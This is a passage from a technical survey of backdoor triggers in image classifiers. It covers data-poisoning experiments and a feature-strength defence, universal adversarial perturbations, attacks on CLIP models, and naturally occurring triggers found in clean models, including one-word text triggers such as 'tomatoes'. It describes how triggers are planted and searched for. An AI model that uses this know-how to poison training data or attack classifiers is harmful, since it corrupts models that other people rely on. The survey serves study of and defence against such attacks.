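- The k-output is the average result on examples with the feature when the training data contains exactly k of them: g(k) = E over z in Φ(S) of E over S′ [ f(z; S′), given |Φ(S′)| = k and z not in S′ ].
- The k-strength is the gain from one more such example: s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

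Here S′ is a random part of the training set, and f(z; S′) is the margin of a model trained on S′ for example z, which is the score of z's label minus the highest score of any other class. For a poisoned image, z's label is the one it carries in the poisoned set, so a high margin means that the backdoor works. Leaving z out of S′ ensures that the model has not memorised it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it noticeably improves a model's results on that breed, while grass is a weak feature because one more picture containing it hardly changes the results.

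To measure a trigger's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to 500 random CIFAR-10 training images (1%) and relabelled them as class 0 (aeroplanes). They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the full training set. For each image z, they took the models whose half contained exactly k poisoned images but not z, and averaged their margins on z. The average margin rose steadily with k on poisoned images and stayed flat on clean ones, so more poisoning strengthened the backdoor without affecting normal behaviour.

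Random halves cover only a narrow range of k. A random half contains 250 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and by chance about 95% of the models had between 228 and 272. The experiment therefore measures the trigger's strength when about 250 examples of it are already present, and provides little evidence about the effect of the first ten.

### A detector for the strongest feature

The formal assumption concerns one value of k. If p training images carry the trigger and each model trains on a share α of the data, then for some δ > 0

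s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp)

for every other feature φ that also occurs in p images. Khaddaj and colleagues give two reasons for it. A successful attack raises the margin on triggered images from a low value at k = 0 to a high one at k = p, so the curve must be steep somewhere in between. And if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one. The first reason leaves a gap, because the curve may be steep somewhere other than at αp.

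Computing strength directly requires knowing which images have the feature, and that is what the defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues got around this with datamodels, an earlier method for predicting how a model's output depends on its training data. The datamodel of an image z gives every training image i a weight w_z[i]. The sum of these weights over a subset approximates the margin on z after training on that subset. If the approximation is good, then

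s_φ(αp) ≈ average over z in Φ(S) of ( mean of w_z[i] over images with φ − mean of w_z[i] over images without φ )

The second mean appears because all subsets have the same size, so each additional image with the feature replaces one without it.

Poisoned images raise one another's margins, so in a square table with a row and a column for every training image, their weights form a block with an unusually large sum. Finding the block with the largest sum exactly is computationally infeasible, and a defender does not know how many images are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues tried ten block sizes from 10 to 5,120 images. For each size, they started from 1,000 random groups and swapped images in and out as long as this raised the sum. They scored each image by how often it ended up in the final groups, removed the 10% with the highest scores, and trained a new model on the rest.

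They tested the method on eight attacks against CIFAR-10, with triggers such as a black pixel or a black 3-by-3 square in the corner. The table compares the attack success rates under this method with those under Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence by Jin, Sun and Rinard based on the assumption that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack | Images poisoned | No defence | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest-feature detector |
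|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 96.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5. Clean-label, adversarially perturbed | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6. Clean-label, adversarially perturbed | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 7. Clean-label, unperturbed | 5% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
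| 8. Clean-label, unperturbed | 10% | 50.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The detector brought the success rate of every attack below 4% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The rival defence did slightly better on the first six attacks and lost less accuracy, but it was much less effective against the last two. Both are clean-label attacks, for which Khaddaj and colleagues expected its assumption to fail. However, it worked well against the other two clean-label attacks, so the assumption does not fail for all of them.

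The second attack exposed a weakness in their assumption. To check it, they estimated the trigger's strength at every image, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, and measured how often a random poisoned image scored above a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was between 97.0% and 99.9% for seven attacks but only 60.9% for the second. A random half of the training set contained about 1,250 of that attack's 2,500 poisoned images, and at that point adding more no longer raised the margin, so the trigger had a strength of practically zero despite its almost perfect success rate. When they trained on random subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, the figure rose to 99.3%. The table's result for this attack comes from these smaller subsets and from removing 20% of the images instead of 10%.

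Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they had poisoned the data themselves. A defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one works, and each attempt requires training 100,000 models, which takes roughly a day on 16 GPUs.

The method also ranks images without testing whether they have been poisoned. It would remove a tenth of a clean training set too, starting with the examples of whatever natural feature is strongest, perhaps the rare dog breed. All eight tests used poisoned data, so they don't measure the effect of removing images from a clean set. Pichler and colleagues make the same complaint about almost all defence papers, which report results on backdoored models but not false alarms on clean ones. The results do support the view of a trigger as a feature, since the method can find the trigger by its influence without any information about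 its appearance.

### A trigger and a universal perturbation in one classifier

Triggers and natural features can contribute differently to a model even when they are hard to tell apart in a dataset. A variant of a small classifier from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how.

Each input consists of 100 numbers, x₁ to x₁₀₀, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single number matches the label only 58% of the time. The classifier adds up all 100 numbers and predicts the sign of the total. For class +1, the total has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so it is positive about 97.7% of the time. By symmetry, the accuracy on class −1 is the same.

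Subtracting 0.4 from every number lowers the total by 100 × 0.4 = 40. Its mean for class +1 becomes −20, and the classifier puts about 97.7% of class +1 inputs into class −1. Inputs from class −1 move further from the boundary. The same vector (−0.4, …, −0.4) works for all inputs, so it is a targeted universal perturbation. Its L-infinity norm is 0.4, less than half the standard deviation of the noise in each number.

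After the shift, each number in a class +1 input has a mean of −0.2 and exactly the same distribution as in a real class −1 input, so neither this classifier nor any other can tell the two apart. A classifier that assigns 97.7% of real class −1 inputs to class −1 must also assign 97.7% of the shifted inputs to it. Tsipras and colleagues point out that such perturbations will transfer between classifiers trained on separate samples of the data. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the rescaled total is a useful non-robust feature, because its usefulness is 0.89 but falls to −0.89 under the worst change within a budget of 0.4.

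A backdoor needs one more number, x₁₀₁, which is 0 in all clean data. The attacker copies some class +1 examples, sets x₁₀₁ to 1 in the copies and labels them −1. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes triggers this way, as adversarial features that are added to the input features and create a spurious correlation with the target. The other 100 numbers in the poisoned examples total about 20 in favor of class +1, so training has to give x₁₀₁ a large negative weight to fit the label −1.

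Suppose the weight is −40. Setting x₁₀₁ to 1 then lowers the score by 40 and sends about 97.7% of class +1 inputs to class −1, as the universal perturbation does. Clean accuracy is still 97.7%, because x₁₀₁ contributes nothing when it is 0. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which attack was used. But the trigger changes one number by 1, for an L2 norm of 1, while the universal perturbation changes the other 100 numbers and has an L2 norm of 4.

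Removing the poisoned examples and retraining shows that the two attacks have different causes. x₁₀₁ is then 0 in every training example, so its weight doesn't affect the loss, and training leaves it at its starting value. If that value is zero or close to it, the trigger no longer works. The universal perturbation works as well as before, because the differences of 0.2 are still in the data.

A model loses accuracy on clean data if it ignores a non-robust feature, but not if it ignores an arbitrary planted trigger, which carries no information about clean labels. The trigger resembles what *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum) calls a watermark, which does not affect a model's performance on typical data but reliably causes errors on the examples that carry it.

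*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) had already described how adversarial examples and backdoors differ from the attacker's side. Both attacks add a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class. To make an adversarial example, the attacker must analyse the model to find such a feature, whereas a backdoor attacker introduces one during training. In the paper's description of earlier pixel-pattern backdoors, a normal model still gives the right answer when the pattern is present. The yellow circle does not fit this description, since it fools a model that nobody has tampered with.

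The example also shows that a trigger can be decisive yet correlate only weakly with the label. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned, the usefulness of x₁₀₁ over the whole training set is about 0.10, half that of a weak number such as x₁. Usefulness is low here because it is an average over all examples, and 99% of them lack the trigger. Feature strength avoids this problem because it is measured only on examples that have the feature.

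A universal perturbation of a clean model can be uninformative. For example, each input might contain 10,000 further numbers that are always 0 in the data and whose weights keep their random starting values of +0.1 or −0.1. Changing each of these numbers by 0.04 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 40. This change is also a universal perturbation, though it has nothing to do with the classes. It would typically shift the score of a classifier trained from new random weights by only 0.4. It is a bug in the sense of Crawford and colleagues.

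### The hat as a test case

The hat is harder to classify than x₁₀₁, because hats occur in clean photographs. Suppose 30 images in a clean training set show a hat, and 20 of those are of cats. An attacker then pastes hats onto 200 more cats. The share of hat pictures that are of cats rises from 67% to 96%, and the model learns to treat a hat as strong evidence for "cat". Retraining on the clean set removes most but not all of this effect, since 67% is still well above the share of cats in ImageNet.

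So whether the pattern's link with the label occurs in clean data matters more than whether the pattern itself does. The clean data already contained hats, but the attacker added most of the link between hats and cats. By this test, the hat is mostly a planted trigger and the yellow ball is an entirely natural one. Whether a trigger is planted is therefore a matter of degree, though it was not for x₁₀₁.

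This does not refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because the test requires a clean version of the training set, which a defender usually lacks. A defender with only the final dataset sees 230 hats, 220 of them on cats. Those numbers could come from an attacker or from a website devoted to cats in costume, and the model would learn the same thing either way. A smaller set of trusted images might not help much. If the clean data has 30 hats in a million images, a trusted sample of 10,000 most likely contains none.

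A natural-looking trigger may also occur in inputs that no attacker has modified. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a backdoor with such a trigger "semantic". One of their examples is a model that rates every review containing a certain name as positive. Similarly, a model trained to label dogs in hats as cats could misclassify an unedited photo of a dog in a real hat. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider this an important difference between semantic backdoors and universal perturbations, which someone must always add to the input.

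A natural trigger, such as the yellow ball, can be a robust feature. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 cannot add a yellow ball to a picture of a dog or remove one from a picture of a tennis ball, so the ball is robust under that budget. It works as a trigger only because the attacker may completely repaint a small part of the image. Turner and colleagues used the opposite kind of trigger, a faint corner pattern that they planted and that stays within a budget of 16/255.

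## What universal perturbations contain

In the classifier with 100 numbers, the universal perturbation consisted entirely of information that separates the classes. For real image classifiers, researchers have to determine empirically what universal perturbations contain, and the first answers came from geometry.

### The discovery and its geometric explanation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues discovered universal perturbations in 2016 and measured their fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. Their L-infinity perturbations had fooling rates of 78% to 94%. They also computed L2 perturbations with a norm of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, about 4% of the norm of an average ImageNet picture. These fooled the six networks on 82% to 90% of new images, whereas random noise of the same norm fooled one of the networks on only 10%. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks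 and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a 4% distortion is often slightly visible.

The perturbations depended little on particular images. One computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled the GoogLeNet network on more than 30% of new images. Perturbations computed for one network also fooled the other five, at rates between 39% and 74%. Although the attack had no target class, most perturbed images were classified into a few dominant classes.

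The geometric explanation starts from the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. For an image x, the smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the class is perpendicular to the nearest piece of that surface. If these perpendicular directions were unrelated across images, a universal perturbation would need a norm of about 20,000, roughly that of random noise that fools the network. The actual universal perturbations had a tenth of that norm, so the directions had to be related. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for many images and extracted the 100 directions that best summarise them. A random vector of norm 2,000 built from those directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images.

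That is far more than 10%, but well short of the rates that optimised perturbations reach. In a follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, called the first account partial and added curvature. They set the distance from each image to the boundary at 1 and supposed that, in m shared directions, the boundary bends around the image at least as sharply as a circle of radius 1/κ. Some perturbation with a norm of at most

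(1/κ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ

then fools all but a share δ of the images. With 100 shared directions, a radius of 4 and δ = 0.1, the norm is about 3. The comparable guarantee for a flat boundary is about 165, too weak to explain such small perturbations. In a test on a small CIFAR-10 network, random vectors from the most curved directions, estimated from just 100 images, fooled nearly 85% of new images. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to cross than a flat one, since only the distance to it matters. In neural networks, the curved directions and the vulnerable ones merely tend to coincide.

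Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that a network classifies images using the same directions along which it is vulnerable. This helps explain why the network has those directions, which curvature alone does not. They extracted curved directions separately for each class. Moving almost any CIFAR-10 picture along one of them raised the score for "frog", so the network classified a deer with a faint diamond pattern as a frog. Adding and subtracting the pattern both had this effect, whereas in the 100-number classifier, reversing the perturbation pushes inputs towards the other class. The patterns look meaningless to people, but a network that stops responding to them loses accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar account a year later.

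### The perturbation dominates the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, set the decision boundary aside and compared the perturbation with the image it alters. An ImageNet classifier gives every input 1,000 class scores, called logits, and they treated the whole list as a description of the features in the input. Let L_a be the list for the image alone, L_b the list for the perturbation alone, and L_c the list for their sum. The Pearson correlation

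PCC(L_a, L_c) = cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ_a · σ_c)

divides the covariance of two lists by their standard deviations. It is 1 if the image's scores survive the perturbation up to a change of scale, and 0 if no linear trace of them remains.

They first tried the measure on pairs of photographs added together. In one pair, the scores of the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the first photograph and 0.19 with those of the second, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's class, "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, the sum received the class of one of its two photographs 445 times, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation. Adding random noise to an image had little effect by this measure. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the image's scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the sum.

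A targeted universal perturbation can influence a network's output more than the image it is added to. Zhang and colleagues computed one for the class "sea lion" on VGG19, a 19-layer classifier. The network's output for the combined input correlated strongly with its output for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with its output for the image alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the image, though less clearly. With an ordinary perturbation, the image remained the stronger influence even though the network misclassified the combined input. Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations are features in their own right, and that images behave like noise relative to them.

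Part of this result follows from the attack's success, because if a perturbation makes the model classify every picture as "sea lion", the scores can no longer depend much on the picture. The more informative finding is that the universal perturbation produces similar scores without any picture underneath, whereas an ordinary perturbation works only when added to the image it was made for.

If the pictures are only a background, an attacker should be able to compute the perturbation from any pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and eight target classes. Perturbations computed from ImageNet's training pictures made GoogLeNet classify 59.9% of test images as the target class on average. With three unrelated collections, two of everyday objects and one of scenes, the rates were 59.8%, 58.9% and 60.0%. But plain white images and random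 noise worked less well as backgrounds.

A backdoor trigger overrides image content in much the same way. The yellow square used by Gu and colleagues caused stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs, although the rest of the sign was still visible. But the universal "sea lion" pattern had this effect on only one network. When Zhang and colleagues applied each perturbation to four other networks, it changed the predicted class of 35% to 83% of images, but at most 1.6% were classified as sea lions. The only exceptions were transfers between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design, with rates of 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. A pattern can therefore control one network's predictions without resembling what other networks have learned about the class.

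### Recognisable parts

Many targeted universal perturbations resemble their target class when magnified. Park and colleagues investigated whether the network responds to the parts that people recognise. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, on a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, such as "bird" and "truck", each combining six of the original classes. They limited the perturbations to an L2 norm of 6, which is about 4 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

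Researchers cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of each universal perturbation, scaled them to the same L2 norm, and measured the attack success rate of each patch alone. The patches with the highest rates looked most like the target class, such as a patch showing a faint bird's head. Ordinary perturbations have no recognisable patches. The less recognisable areas of universal perturbations still contribute to the attack, since replacing the weakest patches with copies of the strongest lowered the success rate of L-infinity perturbations.

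Universal perturbations are also less sensitive to position than ordinary ones. Park and colleagues shifted perturbations across 256 images in steps of four pixels, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, the success rate of ordinary perturbations fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while universal perturbations remained partly effective.

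This tolerance follows from universality if shifting an image usually doesn't change how the network classifies it. Let T be a shift and δ a universal perturbation. Since δ works on nearly all pictures, it works on the shifted picture T(x), so the network assigns T(x) + δ to the target class. Shifting the whole image back gives x + T⁻¹(δ), which the network should classify the same way. So T⁻¹(δ) works on almost any picture x.

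### Little information for a new network

People rely on recognisable shapes wherever they appear, so one might expect a new network to learn more about real objects from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones. Park and colleagues tested this by repeating Ilyas and colleagues' random-target relabelling experiment with universal perturbations. They kept only pictures on which the perturbation had worked, reduced the comparison set to match, and made sure that the original classes did not predict the new labels.

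The new network classified 23.2% of normal test images correctly, compared with 74.5% after training on ordinary perturbations. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the figures were 26.5% and 78.7%, and on CIFAR-10 they were 23.3% and 64.3%. Random guessing gets 10% of images right, but a classifier built on the features of a ResNet-18 with random weights gets more than 30% right.

Some of this weak signal is non-robust, so it does not come entirely from the leakage of robust features that Goh described. Park and colleagues repeated the L-infinity experiment with shifted targets, where robust features point to the wrong class, and still reached 19.1%. They also trained linear classifiers on the features of existing networks, which gave 36.9% for a normally trained network and 22.3% for an adversarially trained one. Amplifying a universal perturbation made it more effective against normally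 trained networks, but it had no effect on an adversarially trained network at any strength tested, even though it contains patches that look like a bird's head.

To find out when the information disappears, they computed perturbations that had to work on K images at once, the "base set", and repeated the relabelling experiment for each K:

| Size of the base set (K) | 1 (ordinary perturbation) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
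|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal test images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The last figure is lower than 23.2% probably because Park and colleagues used fixed training settings for this series instead of searching for the best ones. Sharing one budget among several images can't explain the decline, because an ordinary perturbation with half the budget gave 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for a full-budget perturbation shared by two images. The variety of the images is not the main cause either, because perturbations for a single class gave 23.9%, and those for a single subclass, such as one breed of dog, gave 27.1%. Shapes became clearly recognisable only at about 64 images, when most of the information had already gone.

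For every class, universal perturbations also transferred less well than ones tailored to a single image, both to a ResNet-18 trained from a different starting point and to a VGG16. Park and colleagues counted only images on which the attack had fooled the first network, but the tailored perturbations may have fooled that network by a wider margin, which could explain some of the difference in transfer.

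The evidence comes mostly from one ten-class dataset and one architecture, and only from targeted perturbations computed with projected gradient descent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may produce perturbations with different properties. They found recognisable shapes on the full ImageNet too, but did not repeat the relabelling experiment there because of the resources required.

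### Why a recognisable pattern can be uninformative

A person can recognise a bird from one characteristic shape, but a network needs many cues to sort thousands of real pictures. Suppose 50 faint cues distinguish birds from the other classes. An ordinary perturbation can use whichever ten are easiest to change in its picture, so all 50 turn up somewhere in a large training set. A universal perturbation has to use the few that work on every picture, such as the outline of a head. A network trained on it learns to detect that outline and little else, and most real birds don't match it closely.

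If this explanation is right, more universal perturbations for the same class should add little, since they would all use the same few cues. Park and colleagues did find that increasing the number of different perturbations barely improved accuracy, and that those for one class looked alike. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had considered their perturbations diverse because the normalised inner products between them were at most 0.1. But an inner product compares two images pixel by pixel, so it can be near zero even when both show the same bird's head in different places. Perturbations for individual kinds of bird did differ visibly, and one showed an ostrich's neck, but computing them required a network trained to tell the kinds apart.

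These results weaken the argument that triggers are non-robust features because they act like universal perturbations, which are themselves non-robust features. Universal perturbations carry only a small part of the predictive information in ordinary adversarial perturbations, so the claim that they are non-robust features is only partly true. Triggers act like them in that both can override an image, which requires a large effect on one network's scores. A pattern can have that effect without the link to the label in clean data that it would need to teach a new network about real images. The planted number x₁₀₁ in the earlier example had the effect without the link, and the "sea lion" perturbation had a large effect, but its poor transfer suggests a much weaker link. A trigger may still be a feature in the sense of Khaddaj and colleagues because of its link with the label in the poisoned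 data, regardless of what universal perturbations contain.

### Several classes at once, and networks trained on captions

An untargeted universal perturbation can also contain patterns from classes other than its dominant one. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) computed perturbations by strengthening the activity in a network's layers, without using photographs. The network classified one of these perturbations as a "safe", but smaller sections of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Lee and colleagues then used such sections in place of training pictures, and the resulting perturbations fooled five networks on an average of 90% of images.

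*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP models, which learn from images and captions on the web to give matching images and texts similar representations. Such a model classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a ship". The paper's untargeted perturbations, with an L-infinity budget of 12/255, look to people like buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense text. Yet a CLIP model most often assigned the perturbed images to classes unrelated to buildings. Among types of scene, its most frequent prediction was "cheese factory", for 30.7% of images. Among 100 everyday categories, it classified 99.2% of images as "ray", the fish. The patterns people recognise in an untargeted perturbation can therefore differ from the features that determine the prediction. The agreement that Park and colleagues found may be limited to targeted perturbations,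 whose patterns Huang and colleagues also describe as generally closer to human perception.

A universal change to the image can also produce several different wrong classes. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a visible patch caused a CLIP model to classify people in infrared images variously as zebras, giraffes, elephants and frisbees.

The building shapes probably reflect the CLIP models' training data. When Huang and colleagues used models fine-tuned on aerial and satellite images, the perturbations looked like such images, even when the background pictures came from ImageNet. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the choice of background pictures matters little.

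Their results on transfer differ greatly, however. Huang and colleagues optimised each perturbation against a pool of 64 CLIP models and tested it on nine others. Averaged over ten target sentences and eight datasets, the targeted perturbations sent 80.4% of images to the target, and 57.2% on ImageNet alone. The perturbation budget was slightly larger than that of Zhang and colleagues, and all the models were CLIP models, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, targeted universal perturbations evidently can transfer well. Optimising for many images seems to leave only a few patterns, and optimising for many networks favours patterns that the networks share.

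CLIP models also supply the visual input for systems that describe pictures, and a perturbation does not always remove the original image from those descriptions. Huang and colleagues added a perturbation for the sentence "A great white shark flying over a bridge" to a photograph of a city at dusk, and one system captioned the result "A city skyline with a shark in the sky". This is a selected example, and on average the captions matched the target sentences only loosely. But it suggests that the image can behave like noise in a classifier's scores while the network's internal representation still contains much of it.

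## Trigger-like patterns in models trained on clean data

The universal perturbations discussed so far are mostly faint patterns spread over a whole picture. Planted triggers take many other forms, such as stickers, reflections and colour filters, and clean models might respond to those too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for these natural triggers, which nobody planted, in models that anyone can download. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), by the same team, Tao, Cheng and colleagues, adds experiments on where the triggers come from. The team compares natural triggers to ordinary software bugs. Many security holes in programs are accidental rather than planted, and an attacker can use either kind.

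### A definition that ignores the origin

Tao and colleagues treat a trigger as a function g that turns an input x into an altered input g(x). A model f has a backdoor vulnerability for the target class t if someone can find a g that meets these conditions:

- The model works. Its average loss on clean inputs, E[ L(f(x), y) ], is small.
- The trigger works. The average loss for the target class, E[ L(f(g(x)), t) ], is small. The average covers all inputs for a universal trigger, or the inputs of one victim class for a label-specific trigger.
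- People still see the original class. E[ L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x)) ] is small, where f_h stands for human judgement.

The definition does not depend on the training data, so it covers both planted and natural triggers. It is also broader than the definition of a universal perturbation, because the third condition allows a conspicuous sticker as long as a dog with the sticker still looks like a dog.

Nobody can write down f_h as a formula, so in practice the researchers replace the third condition with a limit on size:

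Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

The function h converts an image into a representation that suits the type of trigger, and Φ measures the distance between two such representations. For a sticker, h leaves the image unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels. A colour filter changes almost every pixel, so for filters h is a separate network that extracts the image's features, and Φ is the L2 distance between the two sets of features.

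This substitute can be too lenient. The composite attack, one of the planted attacks on which the researchers based their search, replaces half of a picture with part of a picture from another class. This stays within the limit of 50% of the pixels, but a person who sees half a dog next to half an aeroplane might well answer "aeroplane".

### How the search works

The search adjusts g by gradient descent, much as projected gradient descent adjusts a universal perturbation. For local changes, g has the form of the patch formula for planted triggers, and the search adjusts both the mask and the pattern. For changes such as filters, an existing network encodes the image as features, a small adjustable layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. In either case, the search minimises

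E[ L(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (size / β)^b ]

The first term falls as more of the altered images are classified as the target class. The second penalizes the size of the change, where λ and k are constants and b is greater than 1. With b = 10, for example, the penalty for a trigger at half the size limit is a thousandth of the penalty at the limit, while the penalty for one that exceeds the limit by 20% is about six times as large. This lets the search use triggers almost up to the limit but discourages larger ones.

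For most types of trigger, the search needed only 100 clean images for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 300 for an ImageNet classifier. Tao and colleagues set each size limit to match the corresponding planted trigger. They measured success on the whole test set or, for label-specific triggers, on all test images of the victim class.

### What the search found

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural triggers in 56 models (40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse program code), with at least one in every model. Three earlier scanners, designed to detect planted triggers, found 24, 53 and 65 triggers. Much of the difference is because those scanners found only patches, while the new search covered a wider range of trigger forms. The total also depends on how many forms and target classes the researchers tried, so it does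 not measure how vulnerable a typical model is.

One natural patch covers 0.9% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels out of 224 by 224. It made VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier, assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted patch that covers 4.6% of the image and conclude that the natural one is easier to exploit. This comparison does not hold in general, because attackers choose the size of a planted trigger, and Gu and colleagues planted one that was a single pixel.

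The table shows results for universal triggers in 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each form of trigger, it uses the highest success rate that the researchers found on each classifier.

| Form of the trigger | Average success rate | Range across the 20 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Half of a picture from another class | 99.95% | 99.86% to 100% |
| Sunrise-like change of style | 89.8% | 74.1% to 98.1% |
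| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9% to 95.5% |
| Faint overlay on the whole picture | 86.4% | 61.3% to 99.9% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5% to 94.4% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 31.5% | 18.9% to 46.4% |

Tao and colleagues note that the first row is unsurprising, because half of the altered picture comes from another class. Warping, in the last row, slightly bends the lines in a picture. The researchers attribute its low success rate to the absence of such distortions in the real world. This fits the view that a natural trigger needs some counterpart in the training data, but they did not test the explanation.

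The definition also led them to a form that none of the planted attacks in their survey uses. They applied the same change to every image's frequency components, which describe the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves. The changes mostly affected fine detail and looked like raindrops or ripples on water. They made the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers assign 89.4% of images to the target class on average.

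In text, a trigger can be a single word. Adding "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a clean classifier's prediction from positive to negative 90% of the time on two collections of reviews. The trigger found for the opposite change was "compelling refreshing refreshing". All 14 text classifiers tested had triggers of at most ten words that succeeded more than 80% of the time.

These two text triggers probably work for different reasons. "Compelling" and "refreshing" are words of praise, so they are legitimate evidence of a positive review, and the classifier's fault is that it lets three words outweigh the rest of the text. "Tomatoes" expresses no opinion about a film. It may appear mostly in negative training reviews, for instance in the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which would make the trigger a spurious feature of the data. But if hardly any training reviews contain the word,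 the classifier has learned little about it, and its effect could be an accident. Counting the training reviews that contain "tomatoes" would help to decide between these explanations, but Tao and colleagues do not report a count.

### Transfer between models trained on the same data

If natural triggers come from the data, a trigger found on one model should work on others trained on the same data. To test this, Tao and colleagues optimised four triggers on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once and tried them on five others, all eight with different architectures. The triggers were a patch and a feature-space trigger, each in a universal and a label-specific version. Most of them succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other five classifiers. The universal feature-space trigger was the weakest, but it still sent about half of the test images to the target class on the three classifiers where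 it worked least well, compared with 10% expected by chance.

A second experiment used three models, each trained on a different random 80% of the training data. Each model was searched for a patch that makes it classify images of one particular class as another. All three patches consisted mainly of blue pixels. Each patch succeeded 92% to 95% of the time on the model it came from and 81% to 96% of the time on the other two. One patch worked slightly better on another model than on its own.

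These results make it unlikely that the triggers are accidents of a single training run, but they do not show that the data is the cause. Two random selections of 80% share about four fifths of their images. The experiment did not include models trained on a different set of pictures with the same classes, or measure whether blue pixels are more common in real pictures of the target class. In the first experiment, optimising on three models at once also favoured triggers that many networks share. Huang and colleagues similarly obtained transferable perturbations by optimising against a pool of CLIP models.

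### What architecture and training add

Architecture clearly affects how well these triggers transfer between networks. Tao and colleagues optimised triggers on two networks from one architecture family and tested them on other networks inside and outside that family. Triggers from the VGG and DenseNet families worked well within their own family and much less well outside it. The exception was the label-specific patch, which worked on almost all the networks, and they believe it originates in the dataset. Patches from the ResNet family also worked on many outside networks, including VGG19, but not on VGG11 and VGG13, which have fewer layers.

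Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small squares and relates them to one another, on CIFAR-10. They compared it with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes a picture by sliding small filters across it. Triggers found on the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but a trigger that made the transformer classify dogs as cats succeeded 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% of the time on the ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger showed recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's trigger looked like random pixels.

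The transformer's trigger is therefore a good candidate for a pattern that both networks learned from pictures of cats. The ResNet-50's trigger could be a flaw of that network, or a pattern in the data that convolutional networks learn and transformers do not. The comparison gives figures for only one pair of classes, so it does not show how common either case is, but it does show that two networks trained on the same data can have different triggers. The 2022 paper presented the dataset as the root cause. The 2024 experiments led Tao and colleagues to call the dataset "an important factor", although they still name it as the primary cause in their summary of findings.

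They also retrained a ResNet-18 while changing one setting at a time. Smaller training batches lowered the success rate of the existing triggers by around 20%, but it stayed at about 50% or more. Changing the number of passes through the data, the learning rate or the penalty on large weights made little difference. Changing the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, noticeably affected the universal patch, and changing the learning-rate schedule affected the universal feature-space trigger.

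All these tests used triggers optimised on earlier models. A lower success rate therefore means that an old trigger fits the new model less well. The new model is not necessarily safer, because a fresh search might find another trigger that works just as well. The experiment shows that training choices influence which patterns a network relies on, but it gives little evidence about how many usable triggers the network has.

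### Natural triggers and ordinary features

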